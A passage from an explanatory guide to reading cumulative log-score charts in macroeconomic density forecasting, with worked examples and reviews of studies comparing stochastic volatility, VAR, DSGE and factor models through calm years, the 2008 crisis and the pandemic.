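The last step is worth doing even if the note seems clear. In Kastner's figure, the benchmark for both curves is the model with constant variance, although the caption describes the curves as evidence in favour of the stochastic volatility model, which suggests that the benchmark is GARCH. The curves end at 176.52 and 166.37. The totals in the table are 7,878 for stochastic volatility, 7,868 for GARCH and 7,701 for constant variance. Subtracting the constant-variance total from the other two gives 177 and 167, close to the values where the curves end.

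### Level and slope

On a chart of cumulative relative scores, the level of the curve is the model's total lead since the start date, and the slope is its relative score in the latest quarter. The level can be negative while the slope is positive, in which case the model has scored worse than the comparison model overall but better in the latest quarter.

The table continues the example above. Growth is 2.5 percent in every quarter except the 21st, when it falls to −3 percent in a crash. The last two columns give the narrow forecast's cumulative relative score, with the wide forecast as the benchmark, for two start dates.

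| Quarter | Growth (%) | Relative score in the quarter | Sum since quarter 1 | Sum since quarter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 5.99 | not started |
| 15 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 8.99 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 11.99 | 5.99 |
| 21 | −3 | −8.68 | 3.31 | −2.69 |
| 22 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 3.91 | −2.09 |
| 25 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 5.70 | −0.29 |
| 26 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 6.30 | 0.31 |

In the column that starts in quarter 1, the narrow forecast builds a lead of 11.99, loses most of it in one quarter and remains ahead. In the other column, the sum is negative from quarter 21 to quarter 25, but it rises in four of those five quarters because the narrow forecast is beating the wide one again. Someone who looked only at the sign in quarter 25 would conclude that the wide forecast was better, although it had scored lower in 14 of the 15 quarters in the sum.

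Researchers sometimes describe a negative total as if the score had fallen throughout the sample. Fan and colleagues scored simple economic models of the pound–dollar exchange rate over 200 months, from November 2000 to June 2017. The benchmark was a random walk, under which the best guess for next month's rate is this month's. All the simple models had negative totals at every horizon in the main table, and the paper concludes that they "are always worse than the random walk". That is a fair summary of the totals, but it doesn't mean the random walk won every month, or even most months, since a few bad months can make a total negative.

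A chart of a rolling average shows the slope directly. *MACROCAST* (2026), which introduces a large pretrained model for US macroeconomic data, includes such a chart for point forecasts. It plots the model's squared-error performance over the preceding twelve months relative to a simple autoregression, and a value below zero means that the model is ahead. For every series, the line crosses zero repeatedly. The chart leaves out everything more than a year old, so it shows which model has done better lately but not the total. A cumulative curve shows both, because the change in its level between any two dates is the model's total relative score for the quarters in between.

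### The start date

The last two columns of the table differ by 5.99 in every row after quarter 10. That is the lead the narrow forecast had built up by then, and starting the sum later throws it away. Write L(u) for the sum from the original start date up to quarter u. If the sum instead starts after quarter s, it becomes

L(u) − L(s).

A later start therefore shifts the whole curve up or down by a constant without changing its shape. Readers can see how a chart would look with a different start date by drawing a horizontal line through the curve at that date and treating it as the new zero line.

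In the example, which forecast is ahead after the crash depends on when the sum starts. The narrow forecast is ahead if the sum includes at least 15 calm quarters before the crash, and behind if it includes fewer. Each total is correct for the period it covers.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* begins its forecasts in 2000, but the charts in its main text restart the cumulative scores in the first quarters of 2008 and 2020, and each covers two years. In 2008 most of the new models first fell below the benchmark, then passed it within a few quarters for most of the study's main variables. Restarting the curves makes the two crises easy to examine, but it removes any lead or deficit the models had built up beforehand. A model that entered 2008 with a lead of 12 and then lost 3 would appear 3 behind on such a chart.

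A start date is easiest to defend if the researcher chose it for a reason unrelated to the results, such as the length of the training sample. Kastner set aside the first 1,000 days for training and began accumulating scores the next day. A date that falls just after a model's worst quarter is harder to trust.

The choice of score can matter as much as the date. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses the CRPS instead of the log score, partly because outliers affect it less. Over the eleven quarters from quarter 11 to the crash, the narrow forecast does worse on the log score, with a relative score of −2.69, but better on the CRPS, with a ratio of 0.86.

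### Converting the gap

As with the Bayes factors above, raising e to a gap in log points gives the probability ratio. After 20 quarters, the narrow forecast's lead of 11.99 means it gave the whole series of outcomes about 161,000 times as much density as the wide one. After the crash, the lead is 3.31 and the ratio is 27. With the later start date, the gap of −2.69 means the wide forecast gave the outcomes about 15 times as much density as the narrow one.

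Ratios like these grow with the length of the evaluation period, so an average per quarter is better for comparing studies. Dividing 3.31 by 21 quarters gives 0.157, and e^0.157 is 1.17. The narrow forecast therefore gave the outcomes 17 percent more density than the wide one, as a geometric average over all quarters, including the crash. The gap of −2.69 over 11 quarters averages −0.244 a quarter, which means about 28 percent more density under the wide forecast.

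In Kastner's comparison, the stochastic volatility model leads the constant-variance model by 176.52, which corresponds to a predictive likelihood ratio with 77 digits. But spread over roughly 2,100 trading days, the lead is about 0.08 a day, so the stochastic volatility model gave a typical day's exchange rate about 9 percent more density.

An average score can also be converted back to a cumulative one. Huber and Koop plot cumulative scores but report averages in their table. Their evaluation period has 181 quarters, so the table's average of −0.023, which looks like a tie, is a cumulative deficit of about 4.2 log points, or a ratio of more than 60 to 1. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a gap of that size could be chance.

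Three checks are necessary before converting anything:

- The logarithm must be natural. A gap of 1 in base-10 logarithms is a factor of 10, or 2.30 log points.
- The score must be the log density itself, up to its sign. Some authors multiply it by −2, which is a common scale in statistics, and the gap then has to be halved. Clark took the scoring formula from an earlier paper, so a reader would have to look up its scale before turning the gap between 7.345 and 8.526 into a ratio.
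- The number must be a sum or an average of scores. The −4.15 that Ardia and colleagues report is a test statistic, an average difference divided by its standard error, and e^4.15 has no meaning as a probability ratio.

### Comparing two models plotted against a third

Most charts show several models against one benchmark, but readers often want to compare two of the models with each other. Both models' curves subtract the same benchmark scores, so the vertical distance between them is the relative score of the upper model against the lower one. If one model is at −2 and another at −5, both have scored lower than the benchmark, and the first has scored 3 higher than the second.

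In Kastner's chart, the stochastic volatility curve ends at 176.52 and the GARCH curve at 166.37. Kastner converts the difference of 10.15 into odds of about 25,000 to 1 in favour of stochastic volatility. If stochastic volatility had been the benchmark, the same GARCH forecasts would have had a final score of −10.15. A very good model can therefore have a negative relative score when the benchmark is strong.

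Even the strongest benchmark may forecast poorly in some respects. The random walk used by Fan and colleagues was known to be hard to beat, and it did beat the simple economic models. But one month ahead, only 4.5 percent of outcomes fell in the top 10 percent of its forecast distribution.

Subtracting curves can also separate effects that a comparison with a single benchmark mixes together. Huber and Koop asked whether letting a VAR's shocks follow a flexible distribution instead of a normal one helps. They plot flexible models with 4, 7 and 28 variables against a 28-variable VAR with normal shocks, and read a positive score as a gain from the flexible shocks. That holds for the 28-variable model, but the smaller models also differ from the benchmark in size.

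Their table lets a reader separate the two effects. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the 7-variable VAR has an average relative score of +0.039 with flexible shocks and +0.278 with normal shocks. Both versions beat the benchmark, but in a VAR of this size the flexible shocks lowered the score by 0.24 a quarter. For unemployment, the scores are +0.979 with flexible shocks and −0.265 with normal shocks, so the flexible shocks raised the score by 1.24. To judge a single feature, a reader should compare two models that differ only in that feature, whatever benchmark the chart uses.

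Subtracting one model's curve from another's fails if the curves start on different dates or use different outcomes, because the benchmark's scores no longer cancel. Ratios have to be divided instead. If two models have CRPS ratios of 0.90 and 0.95 against the same benchmark, the first model's CRPS is about 0.95 times the second's. Test statistics can't be subtracted or divided to compare the two models.

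### Misleading axes and labels

Some charts plot the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, usually on a logarithmic axis. The curve then has the same shape as a cumulative log score, but the benchmark is at 1, and a label of 10 means a lead of 2.3 log points. A lead of 10 log points would be a ratio of 22,000. On a linear axis, the ratio is nearly unreadable. In the example, it would peak at 161,000 and drop to 27 after the crash, which would look like zero even though the narrow forecast is still well ahead.

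A chart of the running average, which is the sum divided by the number of quarters so far, can look like a cumulative chart because both have a zero line and cover the same dates. A steady advantage appears as a flat line on a chart of averages and as a straight climb on a cumulative chart. Suppose that growth in quarter 21 is 3 percent instead of −3. The narrow forecast wins the quarter by 0.32, so its cumulative lead rises from 11.99 to 12.31, but its running average falls from 0.60 to 0.59 because it won by less than its previous average. A falling line on a chart of averages therefore doesn't mean that the model is losing. The sign is the same on both charts, so confusing them mainly affects the size of the gap and the reading of the slope.

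Economists often treat a change of 0.01 in a logarithm as a change of 1 percent, which is accurate only for small changes. An average lead of 0.05 a quarter means about 5 percent more density. But a cumulative lead of 3.31 log points means the density is 27 times as high, an increase of about 2,600 percent, not 3.31 or 331 percent. None of these percentages measures how much smaller the forecast errors are.

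A percentage improvement in the log score itself is a worse measure, because it depends on how the growth rates are scaled. After the crash, the narrow forecast's total is −34.30 and the wide forecast's is −37.60, so one could call the narrow forecast 9 percent better. With quarterly growth rates instead of annualized ones, the totals are −5.19 and −8.49, and the improvement becomes 39 percent. With growth rates written as decimals, both totals are positive and the improvement is 4 percent. The narrow forecast leads by 3.31 log points in all three cases.

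### A checklist for reading the chart

1. Is it a relative score or one model's own score?
2. Which direction is better, and which model is the benchmark?
3. When does the sum start? Redraw the zero line at another date and see whether the verdict changes.
4. Is the curve rising or falling now, and how much of the level comes from a few quarters?
5. Are the numbers sums or averages, and are they in natural logarithms?
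6. What is the gap as a probability ratio, and as an average per quarter?
7. If the question is about two models other than the benchmark, how far apart are their curves?

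## Why does a model lose ground when a recession begins and regain it later?

During years of calm, a model with narrow forecasts gains a little each quarter on a benchmark with wider ones, then loses a lot when growth collapses. If its forecasts widen after the collapse, it can gain during the rest of the recession. Once growth steadies, its forecasts are too wide for a while, and the small regular gains return only after the forecasts narrow. Models with stochastic volatility followed roughly this path in 2008.

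### The width term and the miss term

Take two normal forecasts of the same outcome, the model's (1) and the benchmark's (2). Subtracting one log score from the other cancels the constant and leaves

relative score = ln (σ₂/σ₁) − ½ (z₁² − z₂²),

where σ is a forecast's standard deviation and z is its standardised error, the distance from its centre to the outcome divided by σ. The width term, ln (σ₂/σ₁), is positive whenever the model's forecast is the narrower one, whatever happens. The miss term, −½ (z₁² − z₂²), depends on the outcome.

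The narrow forecast gains 0.69 in log score on the wide one every quarter because it is narrower. Its larger penalty for missing the outcome subtracts 0.09 when growth is 2.5 percent and 9.38 when growth is −3 percent.

Because these two forecasts share a centre, the narrow forecast's total is positive as long as the average squared miss stays below 1.85, or a typical miss of about 1.4 percentage points. After 20 quarters of 2.5 percent growth the average is 0.25. A crash quarter with growth of −3 percent raises it to 1.43, so the narrow forecast is still ahead. Growth of −4 percent would have raised it to 1.95, and that one quarter would have cancelled the lead from the previous 20.

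### Widening after the crash

The narrow forecast in this example never changes, but a model with stochastic volatility revises the width of its forecasts. Suppose the narrow model raises its standard deviation to 3 after the crash in quarter 21, while the wide benchmark stays at 2. Growth is −1 in the next quarter and then returns to 2.5, and the model lowers its standard deviation again in steps.

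| Quarter | Growth (%) | Model's standard deviation | Width term | Miss term | Relative score | Cumulative relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.69 | −0.09 | +0.60 | 11.99 |
| 21 | −3 | 1 | +0.69 | −9.38 | −8.68 | 3.31 |
| 22 | −1 | 3 | −0.41 | +0.63 | +0.22 | 3.53 |
| 23 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.41 | +0.02 | −0.39 | 3.14 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.14 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.29 | −0.02 | +0.26 | 3.40 |
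| 26 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.69 | −0.09 | +0.60 | 4.00 |

The extra width helps in quarter 22, when the model gains 0.22, whereas it would have lost 2.68 with its old standard deviation of 1. In quarter 23 the model loses 0.39 with the wider forecast, but would have gained 0.60 with the old one. The curve is rising again by quarter 25, but it takes 14 more calm quarters after quarter 26 to return to 11.99, almost five years after the crash.

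If the model had overreacted and raised its standard deviation to 10, it would have lost 1.58 in a quarter with growth of 2.5, compared with 8.68 when its forecast was too narrow and growth was −3. The width term grows only with the logarithm of σ, while the miss term grows with the square of the error. The loss from overreacting can last longer, though, because it recurs every quarter until the forecast narrows.

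The forecast density could not have widened in time to help in quarter 21. The usual stochastic volatility model assumes that volatility follows a random walk, so its forecast of the next quarter's variance is roughly its current estimate. That estimate rises only after a large surprise, and one surprise usually moves it only part of the way to the new level.

### Gains in the calm years

Clark's real-time study of US data measures how much a model can gain from adapting the width of its forecasts in a mostly calm period. Its evaluation period covers most of the Great Moderation, the unusually stable decades that began in the mid-1980s. The average one-quarter-ahead score, computed jointly for growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate), was 7.345 with stochastic volatility and 8.526 without it (lower is better).

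In Clark's test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than 0.001. The advantage was smaller at longer horizons: 0.80 at two quarters, 0.35 at one year and 0.64 at two years. The last two were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

These numbers are probably −2 times the log density. In a later study, Clark and a co-author published scores for simple autoregressions of nearly the same four variables over nearly the same years. With growth and inflation annualized, those scores add up to about −4.7. Multiplying that by −2 gives about 9.4, close to the 9.228 for Clark's autoregressions. If this is right, the gap of 1.18 is about 0.59 log points a quarter, so the outcomes had about 80 percent more density under stochastic volatility.

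Most of the gain seems to come from the width of the forecasts. Clark converted each outcome into a normalised error, which for a normal forecast is z. If the widths are right, these errors have a variance of 1. With constant variances and an expanding sample, their variance ranged from 0.205 for the federal funds rate to 0.636 for inflation. The interest rate forecasts were therefore about 2.2 times as wide as they needed to be, which for normal forecasts lowers the score by about 0.4 log points a quarter. With stochastic volatility, the variances ranged from 0.848 to 1.030.

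Rolling samples are a cruder way to adapt the width of the forecast density. They improved the constant-variance model's score from 8.772 to 8.526, a small gain compared with that from stochastic volatility.

The evaluation period stops one quarter before the worst of the 2008 collapse. The study is good evidence that adapting the width of the density forecasts improves them in calm years, but it has almost no evidence about what happens when those years end.

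### The financial crisis

Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models* (a working paper, published as a journal article in 2015), extended the evaluation to the second quarter of 2011. They compared several kinds of time-varying volatility in models of US growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, and reported every result both for outcomes up to the end of 2007 and for the whole period. They scored each forecast as if it were normal, with the mean and variance of the simulated distribution, so the split into width and miss terms applies exactly.

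They also compared the models' one-quarter-ahead scores from 2006 to 2010. Before the crisis, the VAR with stochastic volatility generally scored higher because its forecasts reflected the Great Moderation and were narrower. Some of the extreme outcomes of the crisis then fell further into the tails of its forecasts than into those of the constant-volatility VAR, so the constant-volatility VAR scored higher for a few quarters. After that, the estimated volatility had risen enough for the stochastic volatility model to score higher again.

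The averages in the paper's tables show the net effect of these swings. Multiplying an average by the number of outcomes (92 up to 2007 and 106 up to mid-2011) gives the approximate height of the cumulative curve at each date.

| One quarter ahead | Average lead of stochastic volatility, to 2007 | Average lead, to mid-2011 | Implied sum, to 2007 | Implied sum, to mid-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.222 | 0.193 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
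| Unemployment | 0.187 | 0.162 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Inflation | 0.077 | 0.075 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.316 | 0.284 | 29.1 | 30.1 |

For growth and unemployment, the model's total lead was almost the same in mid-2011 as at the end of 2007, because its losses at the start of the crisis and its gains later on cancelled out. The average lead fell only because the total was divided among 14 more quarters. The total had stopped growing, but a reader who saw only the two averages might conclude that the crisis had reduced it.

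### Longer horizons

At longer horizons, the model did not recover its losses. For GDP growth eight quarters ahead, the stochastic volatility model's average lead was 0.214 up to 2007 and 0.060 with the recession included, which implies a loss of about 12 log points over the last 14 quarters. For unemployment eight quarters ahead, the model was already slightly behind, at −0.065, and its average fell to −0.707, which implies a loss of about 64 log points.

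A long-horizon forecast can't benefit from a wider predictive density until long after the shock. In this study, the model had no data for the fourth quarter of 2008 until the first quarter of 2009. Its eight-quarter-ahead forecasts for every quarter through the third quarter of 2010 therefore did not use those data. At the one-quarter horizon, the delay affected only one forecast.

A random walk in volatility makes this worse, because it projects the current calm forward. Clark and Ravazzolo also tried models in which volatility drifts back towards a long-run average, so that forecasts from a calm period widen with the horizon. When 90 percent of a deviation in log volatility carried over from one quarter to the next, the deficit for unemployment eight quarters ahead shrank from −0.707 to −0.120, and with 80 percent it shrank to −0.054. But for growth eight quarters ahead, the lead in the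 calm years up to 2007 fell from 0.214 to 0.020 with 90 percent carried over, and disappeared with 80 percent.

The most extreme case was UK growth forecast eight quarters ahead. Up to 2007, an autoregression with stochastic volatility had an average log score 0.272 higher than its constant-volatility counterpart. With outcomes up to the end of 2010 included, its average was 2.871 lower, which implies a relative loss of more than 200 log points in three years. Losses this large come from outcomes many standard deviations from the forecast mean, where the normal density is tiny, so the normal approximation itself may account for part of them.

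### Wrong centre or wrong width?

In a recession, growth usually falls below the centre of a model's forecast, and the miss is large relative to the forecast's width. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, illustrate how the centre and width should both change. In their example, the forecast for growth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one period, then shifts to mean −2 and standard deviation 2 as the economy enters a recession. The lower 5 percent point drops from −1.65 to −5.29, while the upper one falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. In their five-variable VAR, estimated volatility tends to be higher when growth is lower, with a correlation of −0.26.

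Suppose growth then comes in at −4. The score depends on which of the two changes a model has made:

| Forecast | Log score at −4 | Gain over no change |
|---|---|---|
| No change (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | −8.92 | n/a |
| Centre only (mean −2, standard deviation 1) | −2.92 | 6.00 |
| Width only (mean 0, standard deviation 2) | −3.61 | 5.31 |
| Both (mean −2, standard deviation 2) | −2.11 | 6.81 |

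Correcting either the centre or the width of the forecast recovers most of the loss. Because these gains overlap, there is no unique way to divide the loss between the two. It is still possible to tell whether centre or width separates two models. If their forecasts have the same centre, they miss by the same amount, and their scores differ only because their widths differ. A surprise that every model missed can therefore produce a large gap in scores, which is not evidence that one model predicted the recession better than another.

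Comparing the log score with squared error and the CRPS helps to find the cause. Squared error ignores the width of the forecast density, and the CRPS penalises extreme misses less than the log score does. Clark and Ravazzolo's tables give the following results for eight-quarter-ahead forecasts from the VAR with stochastic volatility, relative to constant volatility. A ratio below 1 favours stochastic volatility.

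| Variable | Grade | To 2007 | To mid-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Difference in log scores | +0.214 | +0.060 |
| GDP growth | Ratio of CRPS values | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| GDP growth | Ratio of root mean squared errors | 1.041 | 1.007 |
| Unemployment | Difference in log scores | −0.065 | −0.707 |
| Unemployment | Ratio of CRPS values | 1.042 | 1.001 |
| Unemployment | Ratio of root mean squared errors | 1.018 | 0.971 |

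Adding the recession made the stochastic volatility model's log score for unemployment much worse but improved its ratios for point forecasts and the CRPS. Over the whole period, its point forecasts were slightly better than the benchmark's, and the two models tied on the CRPS. Both models badly underpredicted the rise in unemployment, and the benchmark's root mean squared error doubled from 0.75 to 1.50 percentage points. The stochastic volatility model had the worse log score because its predictive densities were too narrow, even though they were centred no worse than the benchmark's.

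Other models lose ground because the centre of their forecast moves too slowly. Many VARs let the coefficients drift as random walks, which Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, argue may poorly capture abrupt shocks such as the financial crisis or the pandemic. They instead tied the coefficients to published indicators of uncertainty, financial stress and confidence. On US monthly data from 1985 to 2023, with forecasts for the second half of the sample, this cut the mean squared error three months ahead by 13 percent for both industrial production and inflation, compared with a VAR with fixed coefficients. A VAR with random-walk coefficients and the same kind of prior cut it by 11 percent for industrial production but raised it by 5.5 percent for inflation. These figures average over calm and turbulent months, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the crises.

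### The pandemic

The pandemic posed a harder problem because the extreme movements were so brief. US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly decline (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*). Standard stochastic volatility models treat any rise in volatility as lasting, so their forecasts stay very wide long after a one-month spike, like those of the model in the table above that still had a standard deviation of 3 when growth returned to 2.5.

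Their remedy is a second source of volatility that lasts only one month. Each month, each variable's shock usually has its normal standard deviation, but with a small probability, estimated from the data, the standard deviation is between 2 and 20 times as large. Only the slow-moving part of volatility carries over to the next month.

In the running example, suppose the narrow forecast is always centred on 2 but has a standard deviation of 1 with probability 98 percent and of 5 with probability 2 percent. In a quarter with growth of 2.5, it scores only 0.016 lower than it would with a standard deviation fixed at 1, or about 0.3 lower over 20 such quarters. If growth is −3, it trails the wide forecast by 2.20 instead of 8.68. This forecast already allows for large shocks before the crash, unlike one from a model that widens its forecasts after a surprise.

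Carriero and colleagues compared the models on 16 monthly US variables, using sums of log scores. Their outlier model fitted the pandemic best and also did well in earlier periods of high volatility. Standard stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007, as the small loss in score in the example would suggest. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, a version that also allowed for fat-tailed shocks (more frequent but smaller outliers) was modestly more accurate than standard stochastic volatility.

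The outlier model is also useful outside the pandemic. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) found from marginal likelihoods that US data from before 2020 contained infrequent extreme observations, and that an outlier component improved even a model with time-varying volatility.

Some forecasters left the pandemic months out of the estimation. Lenza and Primiceri (2022) concluded in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* that omitting them may be acceptable for estimating a model's coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it may underestimate uncertainty. In the running example, leaving out the crash quarter would keep the standard deviation at 1, and the model would lose 2.68 at −1 instead of gaining 0.22.

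Leaving an observation out of the estimation doesn't remove it from the forecast either. Carriero and colleagues point out that an autoregression starts from the latest value, so an outlier still shifts the centre of the forecast. Suppose an autoregression forecasts that half of any deviation from 2 percent growth will persist into the next quarter. After a quarter at −3 percent, it forecasts −0.5 percent. If growth then rebounds to 2.5 percent, the forecast is 3 points too low, after being 5 points too high in the crash. A forecaster can avoid this shift by treating the outlier as missing data throughout, including at the starting point. In the pandemic, that produced much better-behaved forecasts than constant volatility did, but the forecasts could be considerably narrower than those of the outlier models.

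A model that does well in calm years can also stay ahead in a crisis. In *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020), the more flexible model slowly built a lead over a linear VAR until 2019 and then jumped further ahead in 2020, apart from one reversal for France.

### Two decades of monthly forecasts

In *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026) plotted cumulative scores through both crises. Their VARs forecast six monthly US series: industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts, a corporate bond spread and the five-year Treasury yield. They trained the models on data from 1980 to 1999 and scored them from January 2000 to March 2021. They compared three models with stochastic volatility and two, four or six lags with a benchmark that had two lags and nearly constant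 volatility.

The chart shows each model's own cumulative score. Every curve falls steeply in 2008 and 2020, and both times the gap between the curves widens in favour of stochastic volatility.

That seems to contradict Clark and Ravazzolo, whose stochastic volatility model fell behind early in the 2008 crisis. Differences in the data probably explain at least part of the discrepancy. A monthly model can widen its forecasts three times in a quarter, and the one here also includes a bond spread, which may reflect financial stress before output collapses. Evaluating a whole crisis at once also combines the early losses with the later gains.

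The total lead after 255 months was surprisingly small, at about 2.17 log points, or a Bayes factor of roughly 9. Clark and Ravazzolo's averages, by comparison, imply a lead of about 20 log points for growth alone over 106 quarters. The models with different numbers of lags finished within 0.10 log points of one another, and their ranking changed with the pandemic months.

Simulation error could account for gaps of this size. When Chopin and colleagues ran their algorithm 20 times on the same artificial data set, with four variables and 640 scored periods, the variance of the final total was about 8, or a standard deviation of about 2.8 log points. The real data differ from the artificial data, so the error there may be smaller. Still, a difference of 0.10 between lag lengths is far too small to rank them, and a second run could noticeably change the 2.17 lead.

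## Which kinds of model gain in recessions, and which in calm years?

Models with narrow forecasts have mostly done well in calm years, and those that allow for large surprises in turbulent ones, but no class of model gains in every recession or every calm period. The gains in turbulent years often come from a handful of quarters, and the scores of two versions of the same kind of model can differ by more than those of two different kinds.

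### Three families of model over 46 years

Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, an early draft of a 2017 journal article, compared one model from each of the main families that central banks use. They scored one-quarter-ahead joint forecasts of seven US variables: growth in consumption, investment, GDP and wages, hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. The evaluation period covers 184 quarters, from 1966 to 2011, and every estimation sample starts in 1951. They used data as revised up to February 2012, so the forecasts are not real-time.

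Their VAR has four lags. Their DSGE model is a well-known one by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, in which prices and wages adjust slowly and seven kinds of shock drive the economy. The third model is a dynamic factor model, in which a few unobserved factors drive many series at once. It has three factors and uses five extra series, including stock returns, unemployment and a corporate bond spread, but Amisano and Geweke scored it on the same seven variables as the others. In all three models, the typical size of a shock never changes.

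| Period | Quarters | Factor model's lead over the VAR (log points) | DSGE model's lead over the VAR (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1984 | 76 | +68.4 | +49.3 |
| 1985–2007 | 92 | −27.1 | −25.7 |
| 2008–2011 | 16 | −2.7 | +1.8 |
| Whole period | 184 | +38.6 | +25.4 |

The factor model and the DSGE model finished ahead of the VAR only because of the years before 1985. In those years the factor model led by an average of 0.90 log points a quarter, which means it gave the seven outcomes about two and a half times as much density as the VAR did. If the sum started in 1985, the VAR would finish 29.8 log points ahead of the factor model and 23.9 ahead of the DSGE model.

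These eras don't separate recessions from expansions. The United States had four recessions between 1966 and 1984 and two between 1985 and 2007, and most quarters in both eras were expansions. Much of the early gain probably comes from interest rates. The federal funds rate moved little from 1951 to 1965, the years of the first training sample, and its standard deviation was about four times as large from 1966 to 1984. The forecast ranges for the rate from all three models were too narrow, and the VAR's was the narrowest from 1970 to 1983. On a calibration test whose statistic would average about 8 for a correct model, the VAR's forecasts of the rate scored about 4,180, the DSGE model's 1,660 and the factor model's 980.

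Amisano and Geweke also sorted the quarters by how badly the three models scored on average. The VAR's entire deficit against an equal-weight average of the three densities comes from the 50 worst quarters. The VAR did best, relative to the others, in the quarters when all the models scored well. In several of the twelve worst quarters, one model, usually the factor model, scored far above the other two. The notable exception was the last quarter of 2008, when the DSGE model led. The DSGE model's lead over the VAR from 2008 to 2011 is only 1.8 log points, so that one quarter could account for all of it.

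### What the full Bayesian forecast adds

Amisano and Geweke scored every model twice, once with its full Bayesian forecast and once with a plug-in forecast based on the posterior mode, the most probable parameter values given the data and the prior. Over the whole period, the full Bayesian forecast scored an average of 75 log points higher across the three models, which means it put about 50 percent more density on the actual outcome in a typical quarter.

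| Model | Parameters | Share of forecast variance due to unknown parameters | Gain from full Bayes, 1966–84 | Gain, 1985–2007 | Gain, 2008–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE | 39 | 2–4% | +33.3 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Factor | 99 | 4–6% | +40.4 | +5.6 | +5.2 |
| VAR | 231 | 8–10% | +143.7 | −7.9 | +7.2 |

The VAR gains most because it has the most parameters whose values are uncertain. A change that adds only about a tenth to the variance can produce a gain of 143 log points if there are enough large forecast errors. In the running example, raising the narrow forecast's variance by a tenth would lower its score by about 0.04 in a quarter with growth of 2.5 percent and raise it by 1.09 in a quarter with growth of −3 percent. One crash would offset the losses from 30 calm quarters, and the models made many crash-like errors in forecasting the federal funds rate before 1985.

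From 1985 to 2007, the plug-in forecasts of the DSGE model and the VAR scored slightly higher than the full Bayesian forecasts. Clark found that constant-variance forecasts were already too wide in those years, so the extra width of the full Bayesian forecasts lowered their scores in nearly every quarter.

The treatment of parameters can also change the ranking of the models. The factor model finishes 13.2 log points ahead of the DSGE model with full Bayesian forecasts, but 6.9 behind with plug-in forecasts. Switching to plug-in forecasts also increases the DSGE model's lead over the VAR in 2008–11 from 1.8 to 8.4. Plug-in forecasts therefore tend to favour models with few parameters, especially in turbulent years.

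### Financial frictions in DSGE models

The DSGE model that stood out in late 2008 has no banks and represents financial trouble only as a shock to the risk premium. After the crisis, many economists added financial frictions (features that make borrowing costly or limit its amount) to such models.

In *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014) compared a model without financial frictions with two versions that add them, one for firms and one for housing. In the firm version, entrepreneurs borrow to buy capital, some go bankrupt, and banks charge a premium to cover the cost. This version also uses data on business loans and their interest spread. In the housing version, some households can borrow only up to a share of the value of their homes. It also uses data on house prices, residential investment, mortgage lending and mortgage spreads.

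Kolasa and Rubaszek estimated the models on US data starting in 1970 and scored forecasts for 1990 to 2010, up to 16 quarters ahead. They counted outcomes from the fourth quarter of 2007 onwards as the crisis, which gives 71 calm quarters and 13 crisis quarters at the shortest horizon. The table shows average joint scores, relative to the model without frictions, for seven variables similar to Amisano and Geweke's. They fitted a normal distribution to each simulated forecast and report that a more exact method gave broadly the same results.

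| Quarters ahead | Firm frictions, calm | Firm frictions, crisis | Housing frictions, calm | Housing frictions, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.89 | −0.51 | +0.63 |
| 4 | −0.45 | −1.03 | −1.29 | +2.46 |
| 8 | −0.68 | +1.30 | −2.01 | +3.51 |
| 16 | −0.98 | +0.83 | −2.96 | +3.12 |

In the calm years, both kinds of friction lowered the joint score at every horizon. The frictionless model's forecasts were already too wide, and adding frictions usually widened them further. A well-chosen friction can still improve the forecasts of a single variable. In these years, the version with the firm friction gave better forecasts of hours worked than the frictionless model, and both versions with frictions gave better forecasts of wages.

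In the crisis, forecast performance depended heavily on where the friction was. One quarter ahead, the housing version gained on every variable except prices, where it lost 0.73 a quarter because it forecast a much lower price level than occurred. The firm version overpredicted investment by 4.2 percent on average, compared with 1.9 percent for the model without frictions, and it did worse on hours and interest rates. It gained on the joint score only at longer horizons.

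Other work has found firm frictions more useful. Kolasa and Rubaszek cite Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide, who added a similar friction to the Smets–Wouters model and found that it helped forecast the Great Recession, especially when the forecasts took account of current interest rates and credit spreads. The two studies used different underlying models and data, so knowing that a model includes financial frictions is not enough to predict how well it will forecast.

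The housing version's crisis gains were also too small to offset its calm-year losses. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts, it lost about 36 log points over the 71 calm quarters and gained about 8 in the crisis, so it finished about 28 behind. At those rates, its gains would match its losses only if crisis quarters made up about 45 percent of the evaluation period. The firm version finished about 53 behind.

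### Did the housing model see the crisis coming?

Kolasa and Rubaszek suggest that the housing version did well because its data covered the market where the crisis began. Their tables of average forecast errors support this explanation only at short horizons.

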